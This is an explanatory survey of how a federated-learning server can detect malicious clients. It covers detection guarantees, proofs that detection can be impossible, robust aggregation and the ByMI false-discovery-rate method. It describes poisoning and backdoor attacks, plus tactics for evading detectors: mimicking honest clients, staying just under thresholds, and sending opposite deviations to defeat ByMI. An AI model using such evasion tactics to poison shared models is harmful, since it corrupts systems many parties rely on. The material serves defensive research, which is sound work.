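# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning without prior knowledge of the participants

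## Malicious clients and what a detection guarantee promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and keep to themselves. The parties, or clients, train on their own data and send only the resulting numerical changes to the model to a central server, which coordinates the training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly millions of them. Google trains parts of its Gboard keyboard this way. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as medical or financial ones.

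The server receives only a vector from each client and never sees the data, so it cannot check whether the client computed its result honestly. A client that wants to spoil the model, or plant hidden behaviour in it, can send any vector it likes. Whether the server can find such a client without prior knowledge of the participants depends on what "find" and "prior knowledge" mean. Both terms need precise definitions because some versions of the task are provably impossible.

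### One round of training

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, break a training round into three steps. The server sends the current model to all clients or to a selection of them. Each client improves the model on its own data and returns the outcome. The server then combines what it has received, using some aggregation rule, into the next model. The plainest rule is federated averaging:

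new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the update from client i, and n is the number of clients. The server usually takes a weighted average, as Alhawas and Rassam (2026) note in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, but equal weights keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, which stands at 10, and five honest clients send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.0, so the model moves to 11. If the fifth client sends −8.8 instead of 1.2, the updates add up to −5.0, the average is −1.0, and the model moves to 9, so one client has reversed the direction of training. The other four updates add up to 3.8, so a client that knows them can move the average to any target a by sending 5a − 3.8. With more clients, the malicious update has to be larger, but one malicious client is still enough.

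In most of the theory, a malicious client, also called Byzantine, is one that may send any vector at all. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) also assumes that the server doesn't know how many such clients there are or which ones they are. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) lets the malicious clients read every other client's vector, know the server's algorithm and act together. The attacker may have taken over ordinary clients or, as Dou and colleagues allow, added fake ones (Sybils). Some attackers want the model to do worse everywhere, while others want a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger they chose.

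The definition of a Byzantine client does not depend on motive. A phone that returns garbage because of faulty memory is Byzantine too, and a server cannot tell from one vector whether the client is malicious or broken.

### Detection and tolerance

The server in the example could respond to −8.8 in two ways. It could identify the fifth client as the one that sent something wrong, which is detection. Or it could replace the average with the median, the middle value when the updates are sorted. The median of −8.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.9, close to the four honest updates' average of 0.95, so the model ends up almost where it should even though the server hasn't identified any client as malicious.

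That second response, robust aggregation, comes with a guarantee that limits how far the server's output can be from the honest clients' updates. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the designer fixes a number f of malicious clients and considers every possible set of n − f clients. For each set, the squared distance between the server's output and the set's average must be at most κ times the set's mean squared spread, where κ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. For the four honest clients above, the spread is 0.0125 and the median's squared error is 0.0025, a fifth of that. The inequality must hold for every set of four because the server cannot tell which four are honest, and it does not identify the fifth client as malicious. Cambus and colleagues state a similar guarantee in geometric terms, requiring the output to lie inside the smallest ball that contains all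 the honest updates, enlarged by a constant factor.

Detection is also possible without tolerance. If a server identifies the fifth client an hour after the round has closed, the model is still at 9. Removing that client's influence afterwards is a separate task, known as unlearning. Cambus and colleagues also warn that when clients hold very different kinds of data, removing the outliers may lower the quality of the model, since some of them are honest clients with unusual data.

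### Counting the mistakes

A detector makes two sorts of mistake, and the usual summary figures weigh them differently. Take 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a detector that produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the detector flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients that it flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The detector classifies 90 of the 100 clients correctly, so its accuracy is also 90%. But 9 of the 18 clients it flags are honest, and this proportion, 50%, is the one that matters to a flagged client.

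*ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected value of this proportion, which counts as zero when the detector flags no one. It also defines the TPR as an expectation. Because the FDR is an average over runs, a detector with an FDR of 10% may have a much higher proportion in a particular run.

When attackers are rare, accuracy hides how many of the flagged clients are honest. Among 1,000 clients of whom ten are malicious, the same detector, with its 90% TPR and 10% false positive rate, still catches nine attackers but also flags 99 of the 990 honest clients. About 92% of the clients it flags are therefore honest. Its accuracy is still 90%, while a detector that never flags anyone would score 99%.

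When there are no attackers, every flag is a mistake. Dou and colleagues tested several published detectors under this condition. FLAME, which groups similar updates together and treats the rest as suspect, left only 57% of the honest clients unflagged on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. FLDetector, which checks each client against its own history, left 65% unflagged. Neither left more than 68% unflagged on any of the five datasets. Another result in the same table deserves caution. SafeFL-ML, a variant of Dou and colleagues' own detector, flags every client whose loss (its model's error on a synthetic test set made by the server) exceeds the median. They acknowledge that this rule flags about half the clients in any round, yet they report that it classified 94% correctly on CIFAR-10 with no attacker present. The rule as stated could do that only if many losses tied exactly at the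 median.

The same rule shows that a method can tolerate malicious clients without detecting them accurately. If ten of 100 clients were malicious, the rule would flag about 50, so at least 40 of the flagged clients would be honest even if it caught every attacker. The resulting model might still be good.

A detection guarantee is a theorem that bounds one or both sorts of mistake, and a bound on one alone is cheap. Flagging nobody gives an FDR of zero, and flagging everybody gives a TPR of 100%. Qian and colleagues therefore want both: an FDR close to a level that the user chooses, and the capture of every malicious machine that differs enough from the normal ones. The guarantee that Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) give in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* covers one side only. Their detector, CustodianFL, scores each client's model by its distance from a reference model and removes any client whose score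 lies more than λ standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, they show, the chance of flagging an honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At λ = 3 the bound is roughly 0.15%. But the experiments went best at λ = 0.5, which became the default, and there the bound is about 70% and the exact normal probability about 31%. The theorem does not limit how many attackers go undetected.

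A detection guarantee should also specify whether it applies to a single round or to a client over the whole of training. Dou and colleagues have the server ignore a flagged client only for the current round, because an attacker may behave well in some rounds and an honest client may be flagged by chance. If a server instead banned clients at the first flag, a 10% false positive rate per round would remove more than 99% of the honest ones within 50 rounds, assuming independent errors.

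### Four things a server may not know

"No prior knowledge of the participants" could mean the absence of any of four things.

FLDetector needs records of clients' past behaviour, which the server may not have. According to *FedSECA* (2024), FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, measures how far the real update falls from the prediction, and averages that gap over a window of rounds to get a suspicion score.

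The server may also lack lasting client identities, in which case it cannot tell whether updates in different rounds came from the same client. A server needs identities to use records, but it can have identities without records, for instance when a known hospital joins for the first time. Papers often don't state whether they assume lasting identities. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) is an exception, with an explicit condition that malicious clients keep the same identity from round to round. Whether this condition is realistic depends on the setting. According to Avent and colleagues, each client in cross-silo training has a name and can take part in every round. In cross-device training, the server uses no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part only once.

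The number of attackers is a third unknown. Krum, an early robust rule, scores each update by its distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of attackers, so f has to be supplied. The trimmed mean has the same problem because it discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate. *FedUP* (2025) points out that DnC, a detector based on spectral analysis, also needs the number of attackers. The median can be computed without it. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) calls it unrealistic to assume that this number is known, because the clients keep changing. It makes a similar objection to defences that rely on the size of each client's dataset, which the clients report themselves.

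Finally, the server may lack the trusted data that FLTrust requires. FLTrust trains a reference model on a small clean dataset kept on the server, and accepts a client only if its model points in a similar direction to the reference model.

| What the server may lack | What a detector would do with it | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past behaviour | Compare a client with its own history | FLDetector |
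| Lasting identities | Link updates from different rounds to one client | FLDetector, basic CustodianFL |
| Number of attackers | Decide how many updates to distrust | Krum, trimmed mean, DnC |
| Trusted data | Judge updates against clean examples | FLTrust |

A method that doesn't need the knowledge in one row of this table may rely heavily on the knowledge in another. Han and colleagues say CustodianFL needs no impractical prior knowledge, by which they mean the number of attackers and the timing of the attack. But in its basic form, the server stores each client's previous model and compares the new one with it, which requires both records and identities. A variant for more cunning attackers stores no models and instead compares clients with a reference built from the current round alone. Both versions assume that at least half the clients are honest.

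*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) presents a detector that needs neither gradients nor validation data. It tracks each client's reported loss over many rounds, so the server still has to identify clients across rounds and keep a record of their losses. In the experiment, the malicious client starts misreporting its loss only after a warm-up period in which all clients look normal.

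SafeFL, a detector by Dou and colleagues, comes closer to working without prior knowledge of the participants. It generates its own test data from the first 25 or 30 global models, without client histories or a clean dataset. But to obtain those early models, the server clusters the incoming updates and accepts the largest cluster, a step that assumes most clients are honest.

### The terms in which guarantees are stated

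That belief, the honest majority, is the most common assumption in the field. It means that fewer than half the clients are malicious (f < n/2). The assumption can apply to the whole population or to each round, and the two differ when the server samples clients. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws five clients at random each round, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about 16% of rounds.

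Heterogeneity measures how much honest clients differ among themselves. Two hospitals with different patients will send different updates although neither is cheating. Write gᵢ for the gradient that honest client i would compute on its own data at a given model, ḡ for the average of these gradients, and h for the number of honest clients. The standard assumption is that, at every model,

(1/h) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ ζ²

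where the sum runs over the honest clients only. In words, the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average never exceeds ζ². If the four honest updates in the first example were gradients, the left-hand side would be 0.0125. Some authors write G² for the same bound. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a looser version, in which the permitted difference can grow with the size of the average gradient.

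The separation assumption is that a malicious client's update, or its expected value, lies at least some stated distance from the honest average. Qian and colleagues make this distance depend on the number of data points per machine, the number of model parameters and the error in the server's estimate of the honest average. With more data per machine, smaller deviations count as identifiable. They guarantee that the server will catch every identifiable attacker, but not those closer to the honest average.

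An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs its updates to evade it. Dou and colleagues classify attackers by what else they know. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and models of the clients it controls, while one with full knowledge also sees every client's model and the server's aggregation rule. Suppose the server in the five-client example flags any update more than 0.5 away from the median and averages the rest. It catches a fixed attacker that sends −8.8, but an adaptive attacker can send 0.45. The median is still 0.9, so the server flags nobody, and the average drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

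## Proofs that detection can be impossible

If an attacker gets past a threshold of 0.5 by sending 0.45, the server could tighten the threshold or use a better test, but in some situations no test works. The proofs of this describe two scenarios in which different clients are malicious but the server receives the same messages.

### Two situations with the same messages

Suppose that client 5 is malicious in situation A and honest in situation B, and that the server receives the same messages in both. A detector is a rule that turns those messages into a list of flagged clients, so it produces the same list in both situations. If the list includes client 5, the detector has accused an honest client in B, and if it doesn't, the detector has missed an attacker in A. Extra computing power doesn't help, since the messages contain nothing that distinguishes A from B. Randomness doesn't help either,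 because a detector that flags client 5 with probability p errs with probability 1 − p in A and p in B, and these always add up to 1.

In practice messages vary by chance, because clients train on random samples of their data, and the two situations may only make some messages more likely than others. The total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event, so it is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when no message could come from both. The flagging of client 5 is one such event, and its probability in A can exceed its probability in B by at most TV. Therefore

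P(client 5 escapes in A) + P(client 5 is flagged in B) ≥ 1 − TV

*Private Federated Learning with Autotuned Compression* (2023) uses the same reasoning to bound how accurately any algorithm can estimate a mean. An estimate that was accurate under both distributions would reveal which one had produced the data, and no test can do that reliably when TV is small. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) applies this reasoning to personalised models, deriving a lower bound on their error from terms of the form 1 − TV.

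The chance of catching client 5 is at most the chance of flagging it when it is honest, plus TV. Suppose honest updates follow a normal distribution and a malicious client shifts its own by a fifth of a standard deviation. For a single update, TV is then about 0.08, so a detector that flags 5% of honest clients catches at most about 13% of such attackers. If the server can link 100 independent rounds to the same client, TV rises to about 0.68 and the limit to about 73%. If the shift is zero, TV stays at zero however many rounds the server observes.

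### When half the clients are malicious

If 50 of 100 clients report −1 and the other 50 report +1, either group could be the honest one. A detector that flags the −1 group is right about every client if the +1 group is honest, but if the −1 group is honest, it flags every honest client and misses every attacker.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, turn this into a proof about learning. They study personalised federated learning, in which every user has a model of their own and a global model links them. Each honest user has a preferred model and supplies data consistent with it. The guarantee one would like is that, with high probability,

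‖w − θ̄‖² ≤ C²D² + ε

Here w is the learned global model, θ̄ is the average of the honest users' preferred models, and D is the largest distance between any two of those models. C is a constant, and ε is an error that shrinks as honest users supply more data.

Suppose half the users prefer −1, the other half prefer +1, and ε is 1/4. If only the −1 users are honest, they agree perfectly, so D is zero and w must lie within 1/2 of −1. If only the +1 users are honest, w must lie within 1/2 of +1. No number satisfies both conditions, so no algorithm can offer the guarantee for any value of C once half the users are malicious.

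The difficulty grows well before the malicious share reaches one half. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, list a lower bound on κ, the constant in the robust-aggregation guarantee. If a fraction δ of the clients is malicious, κ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 0.125 at 10% malicious, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, drop several conditions that earlier proofs needed, but they still require a malicious share below one half and call the problem unsolvable otherwise. One way past this limit is to let the server return several candidate models instead of one, an approach called list-decoding.

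When the server samples clients, the limit applies to each round separately, so the risk of crossing it depends on how many clients the server draws. *DROP* (2025) models the number of malicious clients in a round as a binomial variable. With k clients per round, the chance that at least half are malicious is

Σ (k choose j) · δʲ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j ≥ k/2

If 20% of the population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, at least half of the sampled clients are malicious in about 3.3% of rounds. The probability of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 96%. With 50 clients per round, it happens in about two rounds in a million. *DROP* also simplifies the formula into a lower bound, 1 − (4δ(1 − δ))^(k/2), which is wrong when attackers are a minority overall. For a ten-client round, it gives 89%, while the actual probability is about 3.3%.

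### A minority that may be honest

Even when most clients are honest, the server may be unable to tell whether the others are malicious. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 5. If all ten are honest, the true mean is 1. If the two are malicious, the honest mean is 0. The server receives the same values in both cases, so it has to use the same estimate v, with squared error (v − 1)² in the first case and v² in the second. At v = 0.5 both errors are 0.25, and moving v towards either mean increases the error for the other, so at least one error is always 0.25 or more. Detection is harder than estimation here because the server can't choose an answer between the two cases. If it flags the two clients, it may be accusing honest ones, and if it doesn't, it may be missing every attacker.

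Telling the server that exactly two clients are malicious would not help. The attackers might be two of the eight that sent 0, which would leave six honest clients that sent 0 and two that sent 5, with a mean of 1.25. The server cannot distinguish this case from the one in which the attackers sent the 5s, and the unavoidable squared error rises to 0.39. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove more generally that, with F malicious users out of N, the constant C in their guarantee cannot be smaller than F/(N − F), which is 0.25 for two out of ten.

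Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, extend the argument from a single mean to a whole course of training. Their model has one parameter, x, and client i's loss is

μx²/2 − aᵢx, with gradient μx − aᵢ

where μ is a positive constant. A fraction δ of the clients has aᵢ = ζ/√δ and the rest have aᵢ = 0. If everyone is honest, the average gradient is μx − ζ√δ, and the best model is x = ζ√δ/μ. If the clients in the smaller group are malicious and merely behave as though they had that loss, the best model is x = 0. Every client answers every request in the same way in both cases. Whatever model the algorithm returns, the squared length of the true average gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is therefore at least

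δζ²/4

in one of them. With δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 5, the smaller group has aᵢ = 5 and the floor is 0.25, which is the ten-client example again. The theorem covers every algorithm and any number of rounds.

Trusted data might help the server in this construction, because clean examples resembling those of the two unusual clients could show that 5 is a legitimate answer. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier methods that overcome differences between clients when the server has the entire training set, but a server in standard federated learning does not. Lasting identities and records would not help, because each client's record is the same in both cases.

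This lower bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor, because the same paper gives a method whose remaining error is also of order δζ². The method, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and passes the averages to an existing robust rule. The averages differ less from one another than single updates do, but a malicious client now corrupts the average of its whole group. The server can tolerate malicious clients this way, but it doesn't identify which client in a group was responsible, because the rule receives only the averages.

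Shi and colleagues find a floor that also depends on the aggregation rule. With the worst rule for a given κ, training cannot reduce the squared gradient below order κζ². Karimireddy and colleagues' bound applies even to the best rule that ignores who sent each update, while this one shows how much error a poor rule can leave. At δ = 0.2, κ cannot be lower than 0.33. Researchers have proved values of 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the median and 8 for Krum, though the true constants may be smaller. In Islamov and colleagues' comparison, Byz-SGDM and Byz-VR-MARINA, two methods with convergence proofs for clients whose data differ, both end with an error of order δζ².

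It is less clear how much the floor matters in practice, because ζ² has to cover the largest disagreement between clients at any possible model. *Robust Distributed Learning* reports that ζ² can be so large that the resulting bound is uninformative. In least-squares regression, the differences between clients' gradients usually grow with the parameters, so no finite ζ² is large enough. The paper's looser version of the heterogeneity assumption gives tighter bounds that match the experiments better. δζ²/4 is therefore not a forecast of the damage. The problem for detection does not depend on the size of ζ², since two honest clients with unusual data are enough to create it.

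Detection can be impossible even when all honest clients draw their data from the same source. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) takes its lower bound from the theory of robust mean estimation. A fraction ε of malicious clients can shift the distribution of messages by up to ε in total variation, and the server cannot tell apart two honest populations that such shifts would make identical. For normally distributed updates and 10% malicious clients, two honest populations whose means are about 0.28 standard deviations apart can produce exactly the same mixture of messages.

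### Clients that imitate honest ones

An attacker can deliberately create such a situation. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all malicious clients send whatever one chosen honest client sends. A filter that judges updates one at a time cannot remove the copies without also removing the original. The attack still harms training when clients' data differ, because the chosen client's update is counted several times and the others carry less weight. To do the most damage, the attackers spend roughly the first pass through the data finding the direction in which honest updates vary most, then copy the client whose updates lie farthest along it.

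Exact copies have a weakness that the paper does not discuss. A server could notice six identical vectors among 25 and flag all six, wrongly flagging only one honest client. The attackers can avoid this by training on data like the honest client's instead of copying its vector. The server then receives what it would receive if six honest clients happened to serve similar users. The total variation distance between those two situations is zero, so the detector flags the imitators no more often than it would flag honest clients in their place. Other attacks hide within the normal variation among honest updates without imitating a particular client.

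Karimireddy and colleagues tested mimicry on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 25 clients, five of them malicious. In the "differing data" version, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients, so each of these clients had only a few kinds of digit. They also ran a test with no attackers, in which the differing data were also unbalanced, with about 500 times as many examples of the most common digit as of the rarest. This test had 20 clients according to the main text and 24 according to the appendix. The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly.

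| Aggregation rule | No attackers, identical data | No attackers, differing data | Mimicry, identical data | Mimicry, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median of each coordinate | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a starting guess, then averages all the updates. The mimicry runs were shorter (600 steps against 4,500), which probably explains why even the plain average scored lower in them.

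Under a mimicry attack where clients' data differed, Krum fell to 37.3%, and the plain average, which has no defence, outperformed every robust rule in the table. The figures are means over three runs. Krum's varied by ± 6.8 points, but the gap between it and the plain average is far larger.

The test without attackers matters more for detection because it had no malicious clients to find. Krum and the two medians are designed to find an update that represents the majority, but no such update exists when clients hold different digits. According to the paper, an accuracy below 90% on this unbalanced test corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. The rules had in effect treated honest clients with rare digits as outliers. Larger training batches would not have helped, since the updates differed because of the data, not sampling noise.

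Bucketing with groups of two recovered much of the lost accuracy. With the geometric median, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2% under mimicry and from 82.6% to 97.3% without attackers, but Krum with bucketing reached only 53.2% under mimicry. Krum selects a single client's update as the most trustworthy, so its choices show directly how badly a rule can misjudge clients. In another of the paper's tests, with 20 clients of whom a few trained on falsified labels, Krum without bucketing selected a malicious client almost every time.

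### Models large enough to fit everyone

Karimireddy and colleagues themselves describe their lower bound as a worst case and offer a way round it. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, a condition called overparameterisation. One model may then suit every honest client at once, even if their data differ. At that model each honest client's gradient is zero, so the honest clients no longer disagree. The authors express this by replacing the fixed bound ζ² with one that shrinks as training succeeds:

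(1/h) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ B²‖ḡ‖²

with the sum again running over the h honest clients. The eight-and-two example breaks this condition. With μ = 1, the best model for all ten clients is x = 1, where eight of them have a gradient of 1 and the other two have −4. The average is zero, but the clients still disagree.

Under the new condition, training provably reaches the true optimum despite the attackers if B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The smallest c in the proof for the geometric median is 16, so if a fifth of the clients are malicious, B² must stay below about 0.005. Honest gradients may then differ from their average by only about 7% of the average's length. Constants in such proofs tend to be pessimistic, and allowing a fixed term ζ² again can lower B², but it also brings back the error of order δζ². In the paper's experiments, wider networks had a lower B²,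 which supports the general idea but doesn't show that a real system meets the condition.

Even where the condition holds, it restores convergence but not the ability to identify malicious clients. It does make some attackers easier to spot, because once honest gradients are close to zero, a client that keeps sending large ones stands out. The authors expect this to help most towards the end of training. An imitator, however, sends small gradients when the client it copies does. A client that does stand out may still be honest but have mislabelled or contradictory data that no model can fit, in which case the condition did not hold.

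Backdoors are a further difficulty because a network with spare capacity may fit both the honest data and an attacker's trigger examples, making the attacker's gradient vanish along with the honest clients'. The convergence theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns the honest clients' average loss, and a model with a backdoor can still minimize that loss. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem.

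### Behaviour and intent

A detection guarantee can therefore cover only clients whose behaviour differs measurably from that of honest ones. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a system in which each client sends a histogram computed from its data. The server scores each client by adding up its distances to the clients farthest from it. With high probability, every malicious client scores higher than every honest one, but only if the histograms within each group lie close together and the gap between the groups is large enough. The server must also know how many malicious clients there are. With more data per client, the honest histograms lie closer together, so a smaller gap is enough.

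If the server applied this scoring to the ten clients above and looked for two attackers, it would flag the two that sent 5. This would be correct if honest clients send similar values, but those two clients could instead be honest and have unusual data. The theorem assumes that honest clients send similar values, and the server cannot confirm this from the messages.

A server cannot determine a user's intent even when it can check more than the messages it receives. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under conditions that linear and logistic regression satisfy, a user can reproduce the effect of any convergent gradient attack by fabricating a dataset and then following the protocol. In their MNIST experiment, 2,000 fabricated examples were enough to steer a global model that also learned from 60,000 honest ones. Such a user could hand over the whole dataset and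 prove that every computation was correct. If the task has no agreed right answer, such as deciding which posts are abusive, the user can also claim that the labels are sincere. Another user may honestly hold the same view and submit the same labels, and Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding such data as outliers can amount to rejecting a minority's opinion.

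## Proofs that one round of updates can suffice

When malicious clients behave measurably differently from honest clients, a server may be able to identify them without having seen any client before. Qian and colleagues give the fullest proof of this. Their method, ByMI (Byzantine Machine Identification), limits the false discovery rate using only one round of gradients, and the server doesn't need client records or the number of attackers.

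Instead of comparing a client with its own past, as FLDetector does, ByMI takes two observations of it in the same round.

### Two gradients from each client

The server sends the current model to m clients, each with n training examples. Every client splits its examples at random into two halves, computes a gradient on each half, and returns both gradients, g₁ and g₂. The server combines all the first gradients into a robust centre c, for instance their geometric median. It then gives each client the score

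W = (g₁ − c)ᵀ Ω (g₂ − c)

Ω is a matrix that puts the model's parameters on a common scale. Without it, the score is the client's two deviations from the centre, multiplied together for each parameter and then summed.

Suppose the model has one parameter and the centre is 0. An honest client's gradients differ from the centre only because of random variation in its examples, and the two halves vary independently. One honest client might send 0.3 and −0.2, which gives a score of −0.06, and another might send −0.3 and −0.4, which gives 0.12. Honest scores are therefore about as likely to be negative as positive. A client with corrupted data has the same corruption in both halves, which shifts both gradients in the same direction. Its score is 3.99 whether it sends 2.1 and 1.9 or −2.1 and −1.9.

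ByMI's score requires only that honest clients' scores are symmetric about zero, so the negative scores show roughly how large honest clients' positive scores are. The squared distance from the centre is a more obvious score, but it is positive for every client. Setting a threshold for it would require knowing how honest clients' distances are distributed, which depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the shape of the noise.

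### A threshold taken from the negative scores

The user chooses a target FDR, written α. The server looks for the lowest threshold ℓ above zero at which

(1 + number of scores at or below −ℓ) / (number of scores at or above ℓ) ≤ α

and flags every client whose score reaches it. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the server flags nobody. The count on top estimates how many honest clients have scores above ℓ, so the whole fraction estimates the share of mistakes among the flagged clients.

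Take twelve clients with the scores 9.1, 7.4, 6.8, 5.2, 1.8, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2, −0.5, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.5, and a target of 25%.

| Threshold ℓ | Scores at or below −ℓ | Scores at or above ℓ | Estimated share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 5 | 3/5 = 60% |
| 1.4 | 1 | 5 | 2/5 = 40% |
| 1.6 | 0 | 5 | 1/5 = 20% |

The estimate drops below 25% once ℓ passes 1.5, the absolute value of the most negative score. The server therefore flags the five clients with scores of 1.8 or higher. If the client that scored 1.8 is honest and the other four are malicious, one flag in five is wrong.

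The proof that this works on average is short. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of clients at or beyond the threshold on the positive and negative sides, and let H₊ and H₋ count the honest ones among them. The share of honest clients among those flagged is

H₊/N₊ = (1 + N₋)/N₊ × H₊/(1 + N₋)

The choice of threshold keeps the first factor at or below α. The second factor is at most H₊/(1 + H₋), which averages at most 1 if the sign of each honest score is a fair coin toss. For example, with two honest scores beyond the threshold, this ratio is 2 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/2, and 0 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.75. Under the coin-toss assumption, the FDR is therefore at most α for any number of clients.

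Real scores are only approximately symmetric. Qian and colleagues show that the FDR is at most α(1 + 5ε) if the probability that an honest client's score is positive, given the score's size and the first gradients, is always within ε of one half. With ε = 0.02 and a target FDR of α = 10%, the bound is 11%.

Although the paper doesn't state this explicitly, the 1 in the numerator keeps the fraction above α unless at least 1/α clients have scores above the threshold. At a target of 10%, ByMI therefore flags either nobody or at least ten clients. In the example above, it would flag nobody, although four scores clearly stand out.

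This makes the method poorly suited to small federations. Suppose three of 20 hospitals are malicious. With a 10% target, ByMI flags either no hospitals or at least ten, of which at least seven are honest. At least 70% of the flags in such a round are mistakes, so the average across rounds can stay below 10% only if the server flags nobody in at least six rounds out of seven. The guarantee holds, but the TPR is at most 14%. The minimum of ten matters much less with 50 attackers among 1,000 clients.

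### Conditions for the guarantee

For real gradients, the FDR theorem adds an error term to the target. If the gradients have finite third moments, then

FDR ≤ α + O(√(n^(η²−1/2) + n^(1/2+η²) δ))

with probability at least 1 − O(m·n^(−η²/2)). Here δ is the error of the robust centre, η is any number between 0 and 1/√2, and O(·) hides constants. The theorem still holds if only slightly more than two moments are finite, but the error then shrinks more slowly.

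The theorem also requires every honest client to draw its examples from the same distribution. If an honest hospital has unusual patients, both halves of its data differ from the centre in the same direction, so its score is positive, like an attacker's. More data makes this worse because it reduces the noise but not the difference.

The server must also be uncorrupted and hold n examples from that same distribution, which is a form of trusted data. The method makes little use of these examples, since the server's gradient is only one of the m + 1 vectors used to compute the centre. In the image experiments, however, the server trained the starting model on its own examples alone.

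An error vector b in the centre c weakens the symmetry because both of an honest client's deviations then contain b, which raises the client's average score from zero to the squared length of b. Attackers can cause such an error by skewing the estimate of the centre. For the best robust estimators, Qian and colleagues quote an error of order √(d/(nm)) + √(ϱ/n), where d is the number of parameters and ϱ is the malicious share. In the theorem, the second term becomes n^η² · √ϱ, so the excess over the target disappears only if the malicious share shrinks as the clients' datasets grow.

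The theorem's probability guarantee also requires a lot of data. For m·n^(−η²/2) to be small, n has to exceed m⁴. With 149 clients, that means about 490 million examples per client, unless the hidden constant is small. The experiments used 400. The theorem explains why the method should work in the limit, but the evidence that it works at realistic sizes comes from the experiments.

To guarantee detection as well, Qian and colleagues add their separation assumption. The minimum distance between an attacker's average gradient and the honest average is a constant times

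√(log n / n) + δ + √d · n^(−1/2+s)

where s is a positive number that can be smaller when the gradients have lighter tails. The last term is roughly the length of the noise in one client's gradient. There must also be many attackers who meet this condition. The server then flags all of them with a probability that tends to one, which the paper calls sure detection. The impossibility results make some minimum distance unavoidable.

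### What attackers can change

The limit on false alarms depends mainly on the honest clients, whose scores must be symmetric. Attackers can disturb this limit by shifting the centre. They can also disturb it by reading the honest gradients before choosing their own, because the proof assumes that the honest signs are independent of everyone else's scores. Detection depends much more on the attackers' behaviour, because their deviation has to appear in both halves.

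Qian and colleagues ensure this by assuming that an attacker's examples come from a different distribution, but that the client still splits them at random and computes both gradients correctly. They leave more aggressive behaviour, such as tampering with messages in transit to the server, to future work.

A client that may send anything could send two opposite deviations, c + v and c − v. Its score is then minus the squared length of v, which is strongly negative. The client escapes detection and adds 1 to the numerator at every threshold up to that squared length. In the twelve-client example, one more client with a score of −10 raises the lowest possible estimate from 20% to 40%, and the server flags nobody.

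A few such clients could protect many others. Suppose the target is 10% and three of 30 attackers send opposite deviations. The numerator is then at least 4, so the server needs 40 scores above the threshold, but only 27 attackers have high scores. If the server lowers the threshold until 13 honest clients also score above it, about 13 honest scores will also lie on the negative side, and the requirement will rise to 170, so all 30 attackers escape. The three protectors do not damage the model, since their two gradients average to c, but the other 27 attackers still can.

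The server could also treat very negative scores as suspicious. It would then need another way to set the threshold, because it could no longer use the negative scores as a sample of honest behaviour.

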